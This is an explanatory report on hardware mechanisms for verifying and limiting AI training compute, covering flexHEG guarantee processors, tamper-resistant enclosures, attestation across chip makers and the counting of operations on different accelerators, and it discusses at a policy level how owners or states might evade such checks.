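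Accelerators constantly exchange intermediate results, so adding up their counts could count the same work twice. Suppose accelerator A performs 3 billion operations and sends the result to B, which performs 2 billion more and sends its own result back. If each kept only a running total, B would send back a total of 5 billion, and A would add its own 3 billion again to get 8 billion. In the proposed design, every message carries a list with a separate count for each accelerator that contributed. A's 3 billion are already in the list B sends back, so they aren't added again and the total stays at 5 billion. For a million accelerators, the list would be about 30 megabytes.

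The guarantee processors stop the run if the total reaches the limit. Otherwise, they sign a certificate of the total when training ends. The total may omit some relevant work, such as failed attempts to generate training examples, because an accelerator passes on its count only when it sends a result.

An update could later lower the limit or add a safety test. The guarantee processor would accept an update only if enough parties had signed it, such as six of nine governments, and different kinds of update could need different numbers of signatures. To stop owners from ignoring new rules, the processor could block the accelerator unless they installed an update every three months, for example. Some owners might want a minimum level of use that no update could take away. But Petrie and Aarne warn that if the permanent part guaranteeing this minimum contained a security flaw, nobody could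 repair it without the owner's cooperation.

### Can the enclosure withstand a state?

Petrie and colleagues want the enclosure to resist "even highly-motivated nation states", because the design is meant to let rival states trust each other's reports. They are confident that some version of the design is feasible, but say early versions may have to compromise on security and on the complexity of the rules. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat the best existing enclosures, but find it difficult to estimate how much it would cost to defeat each additional device.

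That missing figure is c in the earlier inequality, and it largely determines whether the design would work. If a state needed a week of skilled laboratory work to open each enclosure, it could steal the secrets in a few machines but would struggle to free 10,000 of them. If it could open one in an hour, ten workstations running day and night would get through 10,000 in about six weeks. Petrie and Aarne's assessment is, in principle, compatible with either case.

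The 2024 flexHEG memo considered the system a failure if there was even one credible way to bypass it. Petrie and Aarne now say that the system only has to make circumvention not worthwhile for most actors in most circumstances. This standard is more realistic, but a state that openly breaks its commitments could assign thousands of experts to the problem. They might not need to open the enclosures if they found a flaw in the guarantee processor's software that they could exploit on every device.

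### Heat, links and repairs

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* names cooling as a particular challenge for tamper-resistant enclosures. An Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so 72 of them in one rack would produce about 86 kilowatts. A barrier between the chip and its cooling plate must be very thin and conduct heat well. A larger enclosure could surround the cooling plate too, but then air or liquid has to pass through the wall, and an attacker might use the opening. Petrie and Aarne suggest blocking the direct path through the opening with metal-coated foam and monitoring the foam's shape by radio. Alternatively, liquid could circulate inside the sealed enclosure and transfer its heat to a separate circuit at the wall, so no pipe would need to pass through.

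Encryption also takes computing power. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fast links to other GPUs would take the equivalent of about 3% of its computing power, and encrypting the traffic between the chip and its own memory would take about 11%. The second figure is a good reason to put the chip and its memory inside the same enclosure. Special circuits could reduce both figures. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, Nvidia had given few details about encrypting the fast links. In 2026 it announced Vera Rubin NVL72, which VentureBeat describes as encrypting every connection among 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors. For flexHEG, the guarantee processors would also have to control the encryption keys, so that the owner couldn't connect extra accelerators.

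Repair may be harder to solve. Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, according to the figures Petrie and Aarne cite, and hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions. Many such faults may need only a restart. But if 100 of them had required a technician to open the machine, the repair rate would be about 4% of accelerators a year. At that rate, a sealed rack of 72 accelerators would have a 95% chance of needing at least one repair in its first year, and would lose about 14 accelerators in five years if nobody could open it.

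Owners could buy racks with spare accelerators, or seal each accelerator separately and discard the ones that fail. Separate enclosures would also limit what an attacker gains from opening one, but they need a tighter fit around each model of chip and take longer to design. Technicians could instead open enclosures under supervision, but the regulator would then have to make sure nobody used a repair to hide tampering. An enclosure that derives its key from its mesh would also need a new key afterwards.

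Nobody has published a reliable estimate of the cost per chip. Petrie and Aarne guess that a cost increase of 1% to 2% ($350 to $700 on a $35,000 accelerator) would usually be acceptable, rising to 5% ($1,750) if regulations required it and 20% ($7,000) with strong support from leaders. They think an outside group could develop a working system for $10 million to $100 million. A development cost of $100 million would add $10,000 to each accelerator if spread over 10,000 of them, but $100 if spread over a million.

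AI companies may pay for some of this work to protect their own models. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which sets requirements for protecting valuable models from theft, says accelerators need security features that work even when somebody physically attacks the hardware. Such demand could lead to better enclosures, but the companies would want to control the keys and any self-destruct mechanism themselves, and a regulator would have to take that control away from them.

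### Prototypes and the missing test

Several groups have begun to build parts of such a system. Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype that monitors an accelerator's power use in fine detail. A team listed in the PL Network directory says it has demonstrated prototypes of tamper-proof computing hardware at the AI Security Forum and elsewhere. Jonathan Happel, who co-wrote the fingerprinting study, has a company called TamperSec that develops enclosures for AI hardware. In a recruitment post on LessWrong, jonathan h says TamperSec's product prevents nanometre-scale changes to chips and stops attackers from disabling on-chip governance mechanisms. No independent group has published a test of that claim.

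No one has published a test in which a capable attacker tried to defeat a tamper-responsive enclosure around an AI accelerator. The people who designed the radio systems also tested them, using a robot that could not change its approach when it failed. Petrie and Aarne list an attack by an independent team as future work. A useful test would give the attackers many identical enclosures, because they would probably destroy the first few. It would also report the cost of each success.

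Petrie and Aarne wanted the system to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the expected expansion of data centres. In April 2025 they estimated that deployment could take two to four years if the parts were easy to fit to existing accelerators. If makers had to build the system into new chips, older accelerators would remain useful for the most advanced AI work for 3.7 to 7.9 years after the makers began. Tamper-evident enclosures could come sooner, within one to three years, because they can use seals and cameras like those that protect nuclear material. Some older seals of that kind have known weaknesses, but Petrie and Aarne think it would be hard to defeat them across much of a data centre without anyone noticing.

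### Weaknesses from the factory

An enclosure protects everything inside it, including any weakness added before it was sealed. A state that helped design the enclosure could leave it open to a kind of laser attack known only to its own laboratories. It could also hide a function in the guarantee processor to bypass the rules on its own accelerators or sabotage a rival's. Petrie and Aarne consider subtle weaknesses of this kind very hard to rule out.

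Someone could also divert accelerators before the factory adds the guarantee processor and the enclosure, so they would never be covered. Building the guarantee processor into the accelerator makes this harder, because the same production step creates both, but it requires a new design and the chip maker's help.

Petrie and Aarne propose publishing the guarantee processor's design and comparing it with detailed scans of randomly chosen chips to look for hidden functions. If somebody altered the master pattern used to make the chips, every chip would contain the change, so one sufficiently detailed scan could reveal it. If somebody replaced only a few chips during packaging, inspectors would have to scan many more chips to have a good chance of finding a replacement.

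A guarantee processor could also use a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the user configures after manufacture. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes FPGAs for monitoring a data centre's traffic, and argues that they are safer because a saboteur at the factory can't know what circuit the user will load. Petrie and Aarne write that an FPGA's regular structure may also make physical changes easier to spot. A saboteur might still target a part that every configuration needs, such as the one that loads the circuit.

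Another proposal is to put three guarantee processors from different makers in each enclosure and follow the majority. One compromised processor could not approve a forbidden job or block a permitted one by itself. If the device instead halted whenever the three disagreed, any one maker could sabotage it. Neither arrangement protects against a bug in software that all three processors run.

The devices' keys need protection at the factory too. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring production publish its own list of the devices' public keys, so that others can compare the lists and notice a false entry. But even a correct list wouldn't reveal that someone at the factory had kept copies of the private keys. Deriving each key from the finished enclosure reduces this risk, because the key doesn't exist until the enclosure does. The equipment that first measures the enclosure might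 record the key, though, so rival governments would both want to supervise that step.

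## How do accelerators differ in ways that matter for governance?

Most of the designs described so far use Nvidia's H100 as their example, but a rule on AI compute would have to cover chips that differ from it in many ways. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tracks five groups of chips: Nvidia's GPUs, AMD's GPUs, Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips, and Huawei's AI chips. It estimates that these supply the vast majority of the world's dedicated AI computing power. Cerebras's wafer-scale chips are not among them, but their design differs most from a GPU's.

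A mechanism that worked only on GPUs would miss a large share of AI compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Google holds computing power equal to 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world total, and that its TPUs account for almost 4 million of those. By this estimate, TPUs alone supply about a fifth of the world's AI compute.

### The main families

In this table, "not checked" means that the maker may or may not document the feature.

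| Family | Root of trust, attestation and confidential computing | Usage counters | How chips are linked | Sold or rented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GPUs | All three | On the H100, for debugging | NVLink within a rack, InfiniBand or Ethernet between racks | Both |
| AMD GPUs | Root of trust and attestation; isolation and encrypted memory on the newest | Not checked | UALink over Ethernet within a rack, Ethernet between racks | Both |
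| Google TPUs | Not checked | Not checked | Google's own links | Mostly used or rented out by Google; Anthropic planned to buy many in 2026 |
| Amazon Trainium | Not checked | Not checked | Amazon's own links | Rented through Amazon's cloud |
| Huawei Ascend | Not checked | Not checked | Huawei's own links | Sold, mostly to Chinese companies |
| Cerebras wafer-scale chips | Not checked | Not checked | About 900,000 cores on one wafer, with external memory | Both |

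Nvidia explains its protections in some detail. According to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, no software or firmware can read the private signing key in a Blackwell GPU. Nvidia's verification service combines a signed report from the GPU with measurements from the server's processor and compares both with approved values. This attestation depends partly on the processor, which TEE.fail attacked. It also typically happens only once, when a workload starts. That may be enough for a cloud customer, but a regulator interested in a two-month training run would want further checks during it.

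AMD (2026) advertises attestation while the chips are running, encrypted memory and encrypted links for Helios, its new design for a rack of 72 MI455X GPUs. The brochure doesn't use the term "confidential computing" or explain how these features work, so it is unclear whether a GPU could prove to an outsider that its isolation was switched on. AMD tells customers to combine an earlier GPU, the MI350P, with its server processors to get "Confidential AI using AMD SEV", and SEV is a feature of the processors.

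AMD's *Most Powerful Rack-scale AI Infrastructure* explains that Helios is also a reference design, which other companies build and sell under their own names. A verifier might have to deal with the company that assembled a rack as well as AMD.

Google makes TPUs and usually owns them too. If a TPU in Google's data centre signs a report, Google both vouches for the signature and controls the machine, so a regulator that suspected Google would learn little from the report, however well the chip protected its key. Microsoft doesn't make the Nvidia GPUs in its data centres, so it would have to deceive Nvidia or get its help to falsify a report. Sales of TPUs to Anthropic would also separate maker from owner for those chips.

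### Confidential computing across several GPUs

GPU confidential computing can span several GPUs, according to current documentation. People often say it can't, which was roughly true of the H100. This would be a serious limit if it still applied, because rules about training mainly concern thousands of accelerators working together.

The H100's ordinary confidential mode protects a single GPU. To send protected data over NVLink, Nvidia's fast link between GPUs, the chip has to encrypt it with a component meant for copying data, which can slow work down. Nvidia therefore added a second mode, Protected PCIe, which treats the links as secure and leaves the traffic on them unencrypted. It places eight GPUs and four switches in one protected virtual machine, and Nvidia says that attestation covers both the GPUs and the switches. Even so, an owner who wanted to deceive a regulator could try to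 read or alter the data on the links.

Blackwell GPUs have circuits that encrypt NVLink traffic at close to full speed, but the software to use them came later. In release notes from August 2025, Nvidia (2025) still listed confidential computing on the B200 only for single GPUs. In *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a user later reported that systems of eight B200s worked with a newer driver. Nvidia's *Supported Platforms* now lists the B200 for both single-GPU and multi-GPU confidential computing. According to Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions*, Vera Rubin extends this protection to a whole rack of 72 GPUs.

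A training run on 10,000 accelerators would still need 139 such racks, which Nvidia connects with InfiniBand or Ethernet. A verifier would want to know which racks had worked on the same job and whether any others were involved. An attestation of one rack's hardware and firmware doesn't provide that information. FlexHEG's guarantee processors are meant to provide it by encrypting the links within a declared group.

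A rule requiring confidential mode would slow owners' accelerators somewhat. In Nvidia's tests of a B300 system running a large language model, the mode reduced output by 1% to 7.5%, so Nvidia's advertised "up to 98%" of normal performance describes the better results. The tests didn't include training, where GPUs exchange data in a different pattern.

### What a usage counter counts

Ansari considers adapting the H100's debugging counters the cheapest way to meter compute, but the weakest against a hostile owner. He would use them for domestic rules where cloud companies cooperate, and guarantee processors where a regulator needs more assurance. He adds that nobody has published how much passing all of a chip's traffic through a guarantee processor would reduce performance.

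Even without tampering, counters can give different readings for the same work. Accelerators usually multiply tables of numbers in blocks of a fixed size and fill any incomplete blocks with zeros. Without this padding, multiplying two 100-by-100 tables takes 1 million steps, each a multiplication and an addition. A chip that works in blocks of 16 pads the tables to 112 by 112, so it performs about 1.4 million steps. One that works in blocks of 128 performs about 2.1 million. If the first chip counted instructions instead, and each instruction multiplied one pair of blocks, its counter would read 343.

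A verifier could convert between these figures if it knew the block size, the shape of every table and exactly what each counter recorded. But a developer may not want to disclose the shapes of its tables, because they reveal much about the model's design. Training software also often discards intermediate results to save memory and recalculates them later. A rule would have to specify whether this repeated work counts towards a limit.

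### Number formats and skipped zeros

Accelerators can store numbers in 16, 8 or 4 bits. Shorter numbers are less precise, but the chip can process more of them at once. A Helios rack performs up to 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second on 8-bit numbers and 2.9 × 10¹⁸ on 4-bit numbers. If it could sustain those speeds, it would reach the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations in 83 days with 8-bit numbers or 40 days with 4-bit numbers. Both kinds of operation count equally toward the threshold, although a 4-bit operation is less precise.

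Two formats with the same number of bits can also scale numbers differently. AMD claims that the MI455X is up to 15% faster than Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPU at 4 bits, but it measures its own chip in MXFP4, an open format, and Nvidia's in NVFP4. The comparison therefore doesn't show how quickly each chip would train a model to the same quality.

Some chips run faster by skipping multiplications by zero, a feature called sparsity. Nvidia advertises that the H100 runs twice as fast when half the numbers in a table are zero in a fixed pattern. If a meter counts the skipped multiplications, it will show twice as much work as the chip performs.

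Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* deals with these problems by converting every chip into H100 equivalents. It divides the chip's top 8-bit speed, without sparsity, by the H100's. A TPUv7 comes to about 2.3 H100s. If a chip can't work at 8 bits, Epoch divides its 16-bit speed by the H100's 8-bit speed instead. A chip that matched the H100 at 16 bits but had no 8-bit mode would therefore count as half an H100, even if its owner trained only at 16 bits and got the same results from either chip. This is good enough for estimating the world's total compute, but a company close to a legal limit would have reason to dispute it.

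### Total processing performance

The United States' export controls use a measure called total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

The H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second at 16 bits and 1,980 trillion at 8 bits, without sparsity. Its score is the same either way:

990 × 16 = 15,840

1,980 × 8 = 15,840

Total processing performance (TPP) multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes, so a chip doesn't score twice as high just because its maker quotes the speed for numbers half as long. AMD rates the MI455X at up to 40,000 trillion operations a second at 4 bits, giving it a TPP of 160,000, about ten times the H100's. Including the speedup from sparsity would double the H100's score to 31,680, but the US rules exclude it.

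TPP measures a chip's peak performance, so an unused chip has the same score as one that runs all year. This suits export controls, which have to classify a chip before anyone uses it. A limit on training needs a running total of the computation performed, which TPP can't provide.

TPP also leaves out memory and the speed of links between chips. AMD says the MI455X has 1.5 times the memory of a Vera Rubin GPU, a much larger gap than the 15% difference it claims in 4-bit speed. More memory lets a chip hold a larger model, and faster links make it more useful in a cluster.

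Finally, TPP is measured per chip, and chips vary greatly in size. *Characterizing Performance Tradeoffs in Heterogeneous GPU-Wafer-Scale Accelerator Systems* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) lists Cerebras's wafer-sized WSE-3 at 125,000 trillion operations a second, without saying in which format. At 16 bits its TPP would be 2 million, and at 8 bits 1 million. It draws 23 kilowatts, as much as 57 of Nvidia's older A100 GPUs. A rule that let each company own 100 accelerators would therefore let a company that bought wafer-sized chips own far more computing power than one that bought GPUs.

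### Wafers and mixed clusters

Wafer-scale chips also change which governance mechanisms are useful. A GPU keeps most of its data in nearby memory chips, and its owner adds computing power by linking more GPUs. According to Hu and colleagues, a single wafer-scale chip, the WSE-3, can run an entire model by keeping the model in an external memory unit and loading one layer at a time. Limits on chip-to-chip links would therefore restrict its owner less than the owner of many GPUs. An inspector who wanted a snapshot of the model during training would have to get it from the memory unit, since the wafer might hold only one layer.

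Some companies plan to combine different kinds of accelerator. Amazon and Cerebras have announced a system that would use Trainium chips alongside Cerebras wafers, and AMD and Cerebras are working on a joint product for running models, DataCentreNews UK reported. Combining chips lets an operator use the kind best suited to each stage of answering a user's question. Reading the question takes a lot of arithmetic, while writing the answer mostly requires fast access to memory.

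Training is harder to divide. An operator could give each kind of accelerator part of the training data or some of the model's layers, but the faster group would have to wait for the slower one at the end of each step. Hu and colleagues conclude that mixing hardware helps only if the operator can divide the work to suit each kind. They measured GPUs and wafers separately on real machines but simulated the combined system, so their results are only a rough guide to how a real one would perform.

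Artis, Akarca and Achterberg (2026), in *The Principle of Maximum Heterogeneity Optimises Productivity in Distributed Production Systems*, argue that any distributed production system will become more varied as its designers improve it. They base this on an abstract model that also covers ecology and economics, and they don't estimate how soon AI companies would find mixed clusters worthwhile.

Mixed clusters are a problem for a verifier that can read reports from only one kind of chip. Suppose a company trains a model with 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, 60% on GPUs and 40% on wafers. The GPUs would accurately report 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the European threshold. If the wafers had no meter, the verifier could not detect the other 6 × 10²⁴ from the GPUs' report.

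FlexHEG's method of adding up counts would have the same gap. It requires each accelerator to send its results with a list of the work behind them, and a wafer without a guarantee processor would send no list. The GPUs' guarantee processors could reject the wafer's results, but then the company couldn't use the mixed cluster at all. They could instead record the results as coming from an unmetered source, and the certificate would at least show that its total was incomplete.

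### How many accelerators there are

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them, or 78%, to the company that owns them, and attributes about 1.1 million of the rest to China. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners.

Epoch estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle hold over 70% of the world's AI compute, so a US regulator could reach most of it through five American companies. But companies often train models on chips they don't own. OpenAI and Anthropic rent the vast majority of the compute they use, so a regulator would learn little from a list of owners about what either was doing.

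Knowing who owns a chip doesn't tell you where it is either, since American companies often build data centres abroad. In a separate project that covered only large sites, Epoch identified facilities that house about 15% of the 20.2 million chips. Its ownership figures are estimates based mainly on company accounts, analysts' research and news reports. The figures for China leave out smuggled chips, which are the ones that officials enforcing export controls most need to find.

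Very few of these accelerators are close to being covered chips. Nvidia says its Fleet Intelligence software monitors about 100,000 GPUs, which would be about 0.5% of the total.

### How long older chips matter

Suppose the world's AI compute doubles every year and every new accelerator after a certain date has a working mechanism. If nobody retires the older chips, they will provide half of all compute after one year, a quarter after two years and about 6% after four. If compute grows by only 50% a year, they will still provide about 20% after four years.

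Sales can shift to new models quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reports that Nvidia's Blackwell generation has largely displaced the H100 and H200, and that one new model, the B300, accounts for most of the compute Nvidia sells. Older chips also fail, and owners replace some to save electricity. Firmware updates could cover some of the older chips still in use.

The number of older chips would fall more slowly than their share of compute, because each new chip does more work. If the average new chip were four times as powerful as the average old one, the older chips would hold 6% of the compute after four years but still make up 21% of all accelerators. Inspectors have to examine machines one at a time, so much of their workload would depend on the older chips' share of accelerators rather than their share of compute.

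These four years, which match Ansari's allowance for deployment, begin only after development, which CNAS estimated would take 18 months to four years. Every chip made before development ends adds to the uncovered stock. Epoch put the world's total compute at more than 15 million H100s. If that doubled every year, the uncovered stock would reach 42 million after 18 months, or 240 million after four years.

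That stock would still be large after its share had fallen to 1/16. For example, 42 million H100s would make 4,200 clusters of ten thousand, each able to reach the European threshold in about a month. The older chips would be less of a problem for a limit that only the very largest future clusters could exceed, because an owner would need to combine far more chips to exceed it.

The calculation also assumes that every maker takes part. If chips that supply a fifth of all new compute never carried the mechanism, the uncovered share after four years would be 25% instead of 6%. It would keep falling as older chips made up less of the total, but it would never drop below 20%.

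## Can mechanisms work across makers without a common standard?

A regulator could cover every maker's chips even if the makers built different mechanisms. It could accept one kind of evidence from an Nvidia GPU and another from a TPU, provided that it could use both to answer the same question.

### What a verifier needs from every chip

Whatever a chip's design, the verifier needs its unique identity, proof of the firmware it is running, and a fresh response rather than a replayed one. The chip must state its claims, such as an amount of computation, in agreed units. The verifier must also be able to stop accepting compromised keys and firmware versions.

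| Requirement | What each maker could decide | What has to be the same for all |
|---|---|---|
| Unique identity | How the chip stores its key, and how it signs | No two chips share an identity, and a chip keeps its identity when sold |
| Proof of firmware | How the chip takes the fingerprint | The verifier can match each fingerprint to a version that somebody has reviewed |
| Fresh answer | The format of the message | The owner can't prepare or reuse answers, and must reply by a deadline |
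| Claim in agreed units | Which counters or sensors supply the figure | What the unit means and which work counts |
| Revocation | How the maker delivers repairs | The verifier can reject a broken key or version without the maker's consent |

Software can easily convert between message formats, but it can't always convert one maker's count into another's, because the chip may not have recorded the block sizes and table shapes needed to do so. Makers therefore have to agree on units before they design the counters.

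To show that a report is fresh, a chip can sign a random number from the verifier, the time on a synchronised clock, or a number that identifies the current period. Any of these could work for a monthly total, although an owner might tamper with the chip's clock. A location check needs the random number, because otherwise the owner could collect a signed reply in advance and store it near the server running the check.

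Revocation may cause the most disputes. If only the maker can revoke a key, a regulator has to persuade the maker to declare its own products untrustworthy. A regulator could keep its own list of rejected keys and versions, but someone would still have to tell it about flaws.

### Letting makers choose the method

A government can specify what a mechanism must achieve and let each maker decide how. The Chip Security Act takes roughly this approach to diverted chips. CNAS recommended that the Commerce Department define a set of security and governance features and, as an incentive, exempt exported chips that have them from new restrictions. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* also calls for flexible mechanisms, because chip designs and the networks between chips vary widely.

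Letting each maker choose how to meet a rule suits the way companies sell accelerators. Google could meet a location rule for the TPUs in its own buildings by admitting auditors, while Nvidia, whose GPUs go to many buyers, might prefer to have its chips send signed replies to timing servers. If a method failed, the maker could also replace it without waiting for a new law.

However, the rule must describe the result precisely enough for somebody to test it. If it only required "secure" location reports, each maker would decide what that meant, and competition would favour the cheapest interpretation. A stricter rule might require a chip to show once a day that it was outside the restricted countries. It could also require that an independent team with ten chips, $1 million and three months had tried and failed to fake the chip's report.

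The regulator would need such a test for every method. Five makers that each released one new chip a year would need 25 tests in five years, at a cost of $25 million, or about the price of 700 accelerators. A government could afford that, but it might have more trouble finding enough skilled testers and persuading makers to give them the details of unreleased chips.

### Sharing components and protocols

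Makers could reduce this work by using the same parts, such as Caliptra, an open-source root of trust that a maker can build into its own chip. According to the Microsoft blog post *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025), Microsoft, AMD, Google and Nvidia established the project in 2022.

When a chip with Caliptra starts, Caliptra receives and stores fingerprints of the firmware and settings the chip is loading, and signs a report with a key derived from a secret unique to that chip. The CHIPS Alliance (2025), which hosts the project, intends makers to adopt the code without modification. The complete version has about 1.64 million logic gates, or about 6.6 million transistors at four per gate. That is less than 0.01% of the number in an H100, so lack of space is a poor reason to refuse it.

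Google and Microsoft have committed to using Caliptra in their own cloud chips, and AMD in its server chips. The specification doesn't list a similar commitment from Nvidia, although Nvidia helped found the project. It also doesn't state whether Google's commitment includes TPUs.

Caliptra would provide a chip's identity and proof of which firmware it is running, but it doesn't count operations, check the chip's location or enforce a licence. It could support a mechanism that does these things. For example, Caliptra could include the metering firmware's fingerprint in its report and sign the total operation count. The verifier would then know which program had produced the count, but not whether the owner had interfered with the counter itself.

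The project's security goals also reflect the needs of cloud companies. They exclude attacks that open the chip's package or strip away its layers, and the project strongly recommends defences against voltage disturbance and power measurement. Caliptra lets the chip's owner block firmware updates that the owner hasn't authorised. This protects a cloud company from unwanted changes, but an owner under export controls could use it to refuse a security fix. The regulator would need to set a date after which it would reject the old version.

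OpenTitan is another open-source root of trust, launched by Google and several partners in 2019. The Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site, reported in March that OpenTitan had begun shipping in Dell Chromebooks and that Google planned to use it in data centres later in the year. In the Chromebooks, it is a separate chip made by Nuvoton. The CHIPS Alliance warns that a reasonably skilled attacker with physical access can bypass the checks of a separate root-of-trust chip, and considers one inside the main chip much harder to defeat. An accelerator maker would therefore gain more by building a root of trust into the accelerator than by putting one next to it.

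The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) is a standard protocol from the industry body DMTF that lets one device request another's certificates and a signed list of measurements, usually firmware fingerprints. Nvidia's GPUs respond to these requests, and Axiado, which makes security chips, says it has demonstrated SPDM on a chip that works with AMD-based servers.

Even with SPDM, some functions differ by maker. The CHIPS Alliance (2026) explains that SPDM has lacked a standard way for data centre operators to install their own identity certificates, so they have had to deal with each maker separately. It expects version 1.5 to add one. A regulator could use the same function to give each chip an official certificate, but the certificate would have to stay tied to the chip's factory identity so that a resold chip could not pass as a new one.

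The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, has a more general scheme. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues (2023), in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, define three roles: an attester produces evidence, a verifier judges it, and a relying party acts on the result. For an export control, these might be the chip, a checking service and the Commerce Department. The architecture does not prescribe a type of processor, the content of the claims or a protocol, so it can describe any accelerator. But two makers could both follow it and still be unable to read each other's reports. It is also an informational document, which no maker has to follow.

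| Scheme | What it settles | Known use | What governance would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caliptra | Identity, firmware measurement and signed reports | Commitments from Google, Microsoft and AMD | A governance function, and protection against an owner who opens the chip |
| OpenTitan | An open root of trust that checks firmware | Chromebooks; Google planned data centre use | A secure connection to the accelerator, and a governance function |
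| SPDM | How devices request and return signed measurements | Nvidia GPUs, among others | An agreed meaning for claims about computation |
| IETF architecture | The roles of those who produce, judge and use evidence | A basis for several newer drafts | Formats, claims and units |

A regulator could reasonably require SPDM and a root of trust at least as strong as Caliptra from every maker that wanted its chips to count as covered. None of the four defines an operation or a permitted location, so governments would have to define those.

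### Translating each maker's evidence

If makers won't agree on a format, the verifier can translate each maker's evidence into common terms. *Remote Attestation with Multiple Verifiers* (Deshpande, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a draft by engineers from Arm, Huawei's French subsidiary and the Fraunhofer research institute, describes how. A server sends all its evidence to a lead verifier, which splits it up by component, sends each part to a service that can interpret it, and combines the signed results into one report.

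Deshpande and colleagues doubt that one verifier could check everything. Data centres keep adding new kinds of hardware, and any single organisation may lack the knowledge, money or legal authority to check them all. Some makers also don't want to reveal their lists of approved firmware fingerprints, so they run the checking services themselves.

A cloud customer who already trusts Nvidia can accept an Nvidia service's assessment of Nvidia's chips. But an American regulator would have little reason to believe a Huawei service's report on whether Huawei's chips complied with an American rule. The regulator could run the service itself if Huawei handed over its public keys and approved fingerprints, though other makers prefer to keep such information private.

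A compromised lead verifier could approve false evidence from every maker at once. Deshpande and colleagues want the lead verifier's operation to be auditable, and require each checking service to sign its result. Under a treaty, two rival states could each run a lead verifier on the same evidence and compare their conclusions. The chip could sign a random number that both states had helped generate, to prove to each that its answer was fresh.

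The software is at an early stage. Slides from the 2026 FOSDEM conference describe Project Veraison's work on an open-source lead verifier. The IETF's working group had adopted the design by May, but it was still a draft.

Engineers from Microsoft, Intel and Nvidia have defined common claims for one combination of products, an Intel processor and the Nvidia GPUs attached to it in Microsoft's cloud (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026, *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*). The claims include whether each signature is valid, whether the GPU's certificate has been revoked, and whether the components are provably bound to each other.

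This shows that competitors can agree on a shared vocabulary when their customers need it. But the profile is meant to help a customer decide whether to send secrets to one virtual machine. It assumes that nobody adds a GPU after the check, and that GPUs don't pass confidential data directly to each other. Large training runs depend on these direct transfers, so a regulator would need a different profile for those runs.

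Translation can't supply evidence that a chip never produced. If a chip has no signing key or no trustworthy counter, a translator can accurately report only that the information is missing.

### A cluster with chips from three makers

Suppose a company trains a model for 29 days on 10,000 accelerators from makers A, B and C. The chips from A and B sign their own reports, in different formats that the verifier can translate. C's chips communicate only with their host server, which signs a report on their behalf.

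| Maker | Accelerators | Operations reported | Who signs the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5,000 | 5 × 10²⁴ | Each accelerator |
| B | 3,000 | 3 × 10²⁴ | Each accelerator |
| C | 2,000 | 1 × 10²⁴ | The host |

The reported total is 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the European threshold of 10²⁵. The example assumes that the counters on A's and B's chips are sound and count in the same units.

The host's signature shows only what the host recorded about C's chips. *Taxonomy of Composite Attesters* (Richardson, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026) explains that in older computers the main processor could read an attached card's memory directly, so it could describe the card reliably. Cards on modern connections run their own firmware, which can send the host the expected values even when they are false. A host that has not been tampered with might therefore pass on a false figure. An owner who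 had extracted the server's keys, as the TEE.fail researchers did, could also forge the host's report.

The verifier can still put an upper limit on C's contribution. If each of C's chips can perform at most 8 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 2,000 of them could have performed at most 4 × 10²⁴ operations in 29 days. The true total is therefore between 8 × 10²⁴ and 12 × 10²⁴, and the threshold is in the middle of that range.

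| Statement about the whole job | Can the verifier rely on it? |
|---|---|
| The 10,000 chips performed at least 8 × 10²⁴ operations | Yes, from A's and B's reports |
| They performed fewer than 10²⁵ operations | No, because C's chips may have done more than the host reported |
| Every chip ran approved firmware | No, because C's chips didn't sign for theirs |
| No other accelerators took part | No, and better reports from C wouldn't be enough to prove it |

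A limit on the whole job is only as reliable as the weakest kind of chip used, because the owner decides which chips do which work. If C's chips are the easiest to lie about, a dishonest company will give them the work it wants to hide. Similarly, Kostal and colleagues expect a customer to release secrets only if every component passes, and they currently prefer to set the overall result to the lowest component's result.

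A verifier can still put a limit on the total if only a few chips are weak. If the cluster had only 400 of C's chips, they could have added at most 0.8 × 10²⁴ operations, and the total couldn't have exceeded 8.8 × 10²⁴. The verifier could then certify that the job stayed under the threshold without relying on the host's account of what those chips did. But it would need to know that there were only 400, perhaps from an inspection or C's sales records.

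The last row of the table is a problem even when every chip signs its own report. *An EAT Profile for Composite Platform Attestation* (Sun, Krishnamurthy and Golizadeh Mojarad, 2026) proposes a single signed report for a whole server. The report keeps each device's own signature, so whoever collects the evidence can't forge a device's part of it. But the collector can leave a device out, so the verifier has to compare the report with a list of what the server should contain, and that list can't come from the owner. The proposal also doesn't try to prove which physical slot a device occupies.

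The same proposal suggests a remedy for C. If C's chips can already sign measurements for the host, the host could send those signed measurements to the verifier unaltered, with the verifier's random number included in them. The verifier could then check the identity and firmware of C's chips directly, and their count if the signed measurements included it. This might need only a software update. If C's chips have no signing key, C would have to design new chips.

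### One shared design or several

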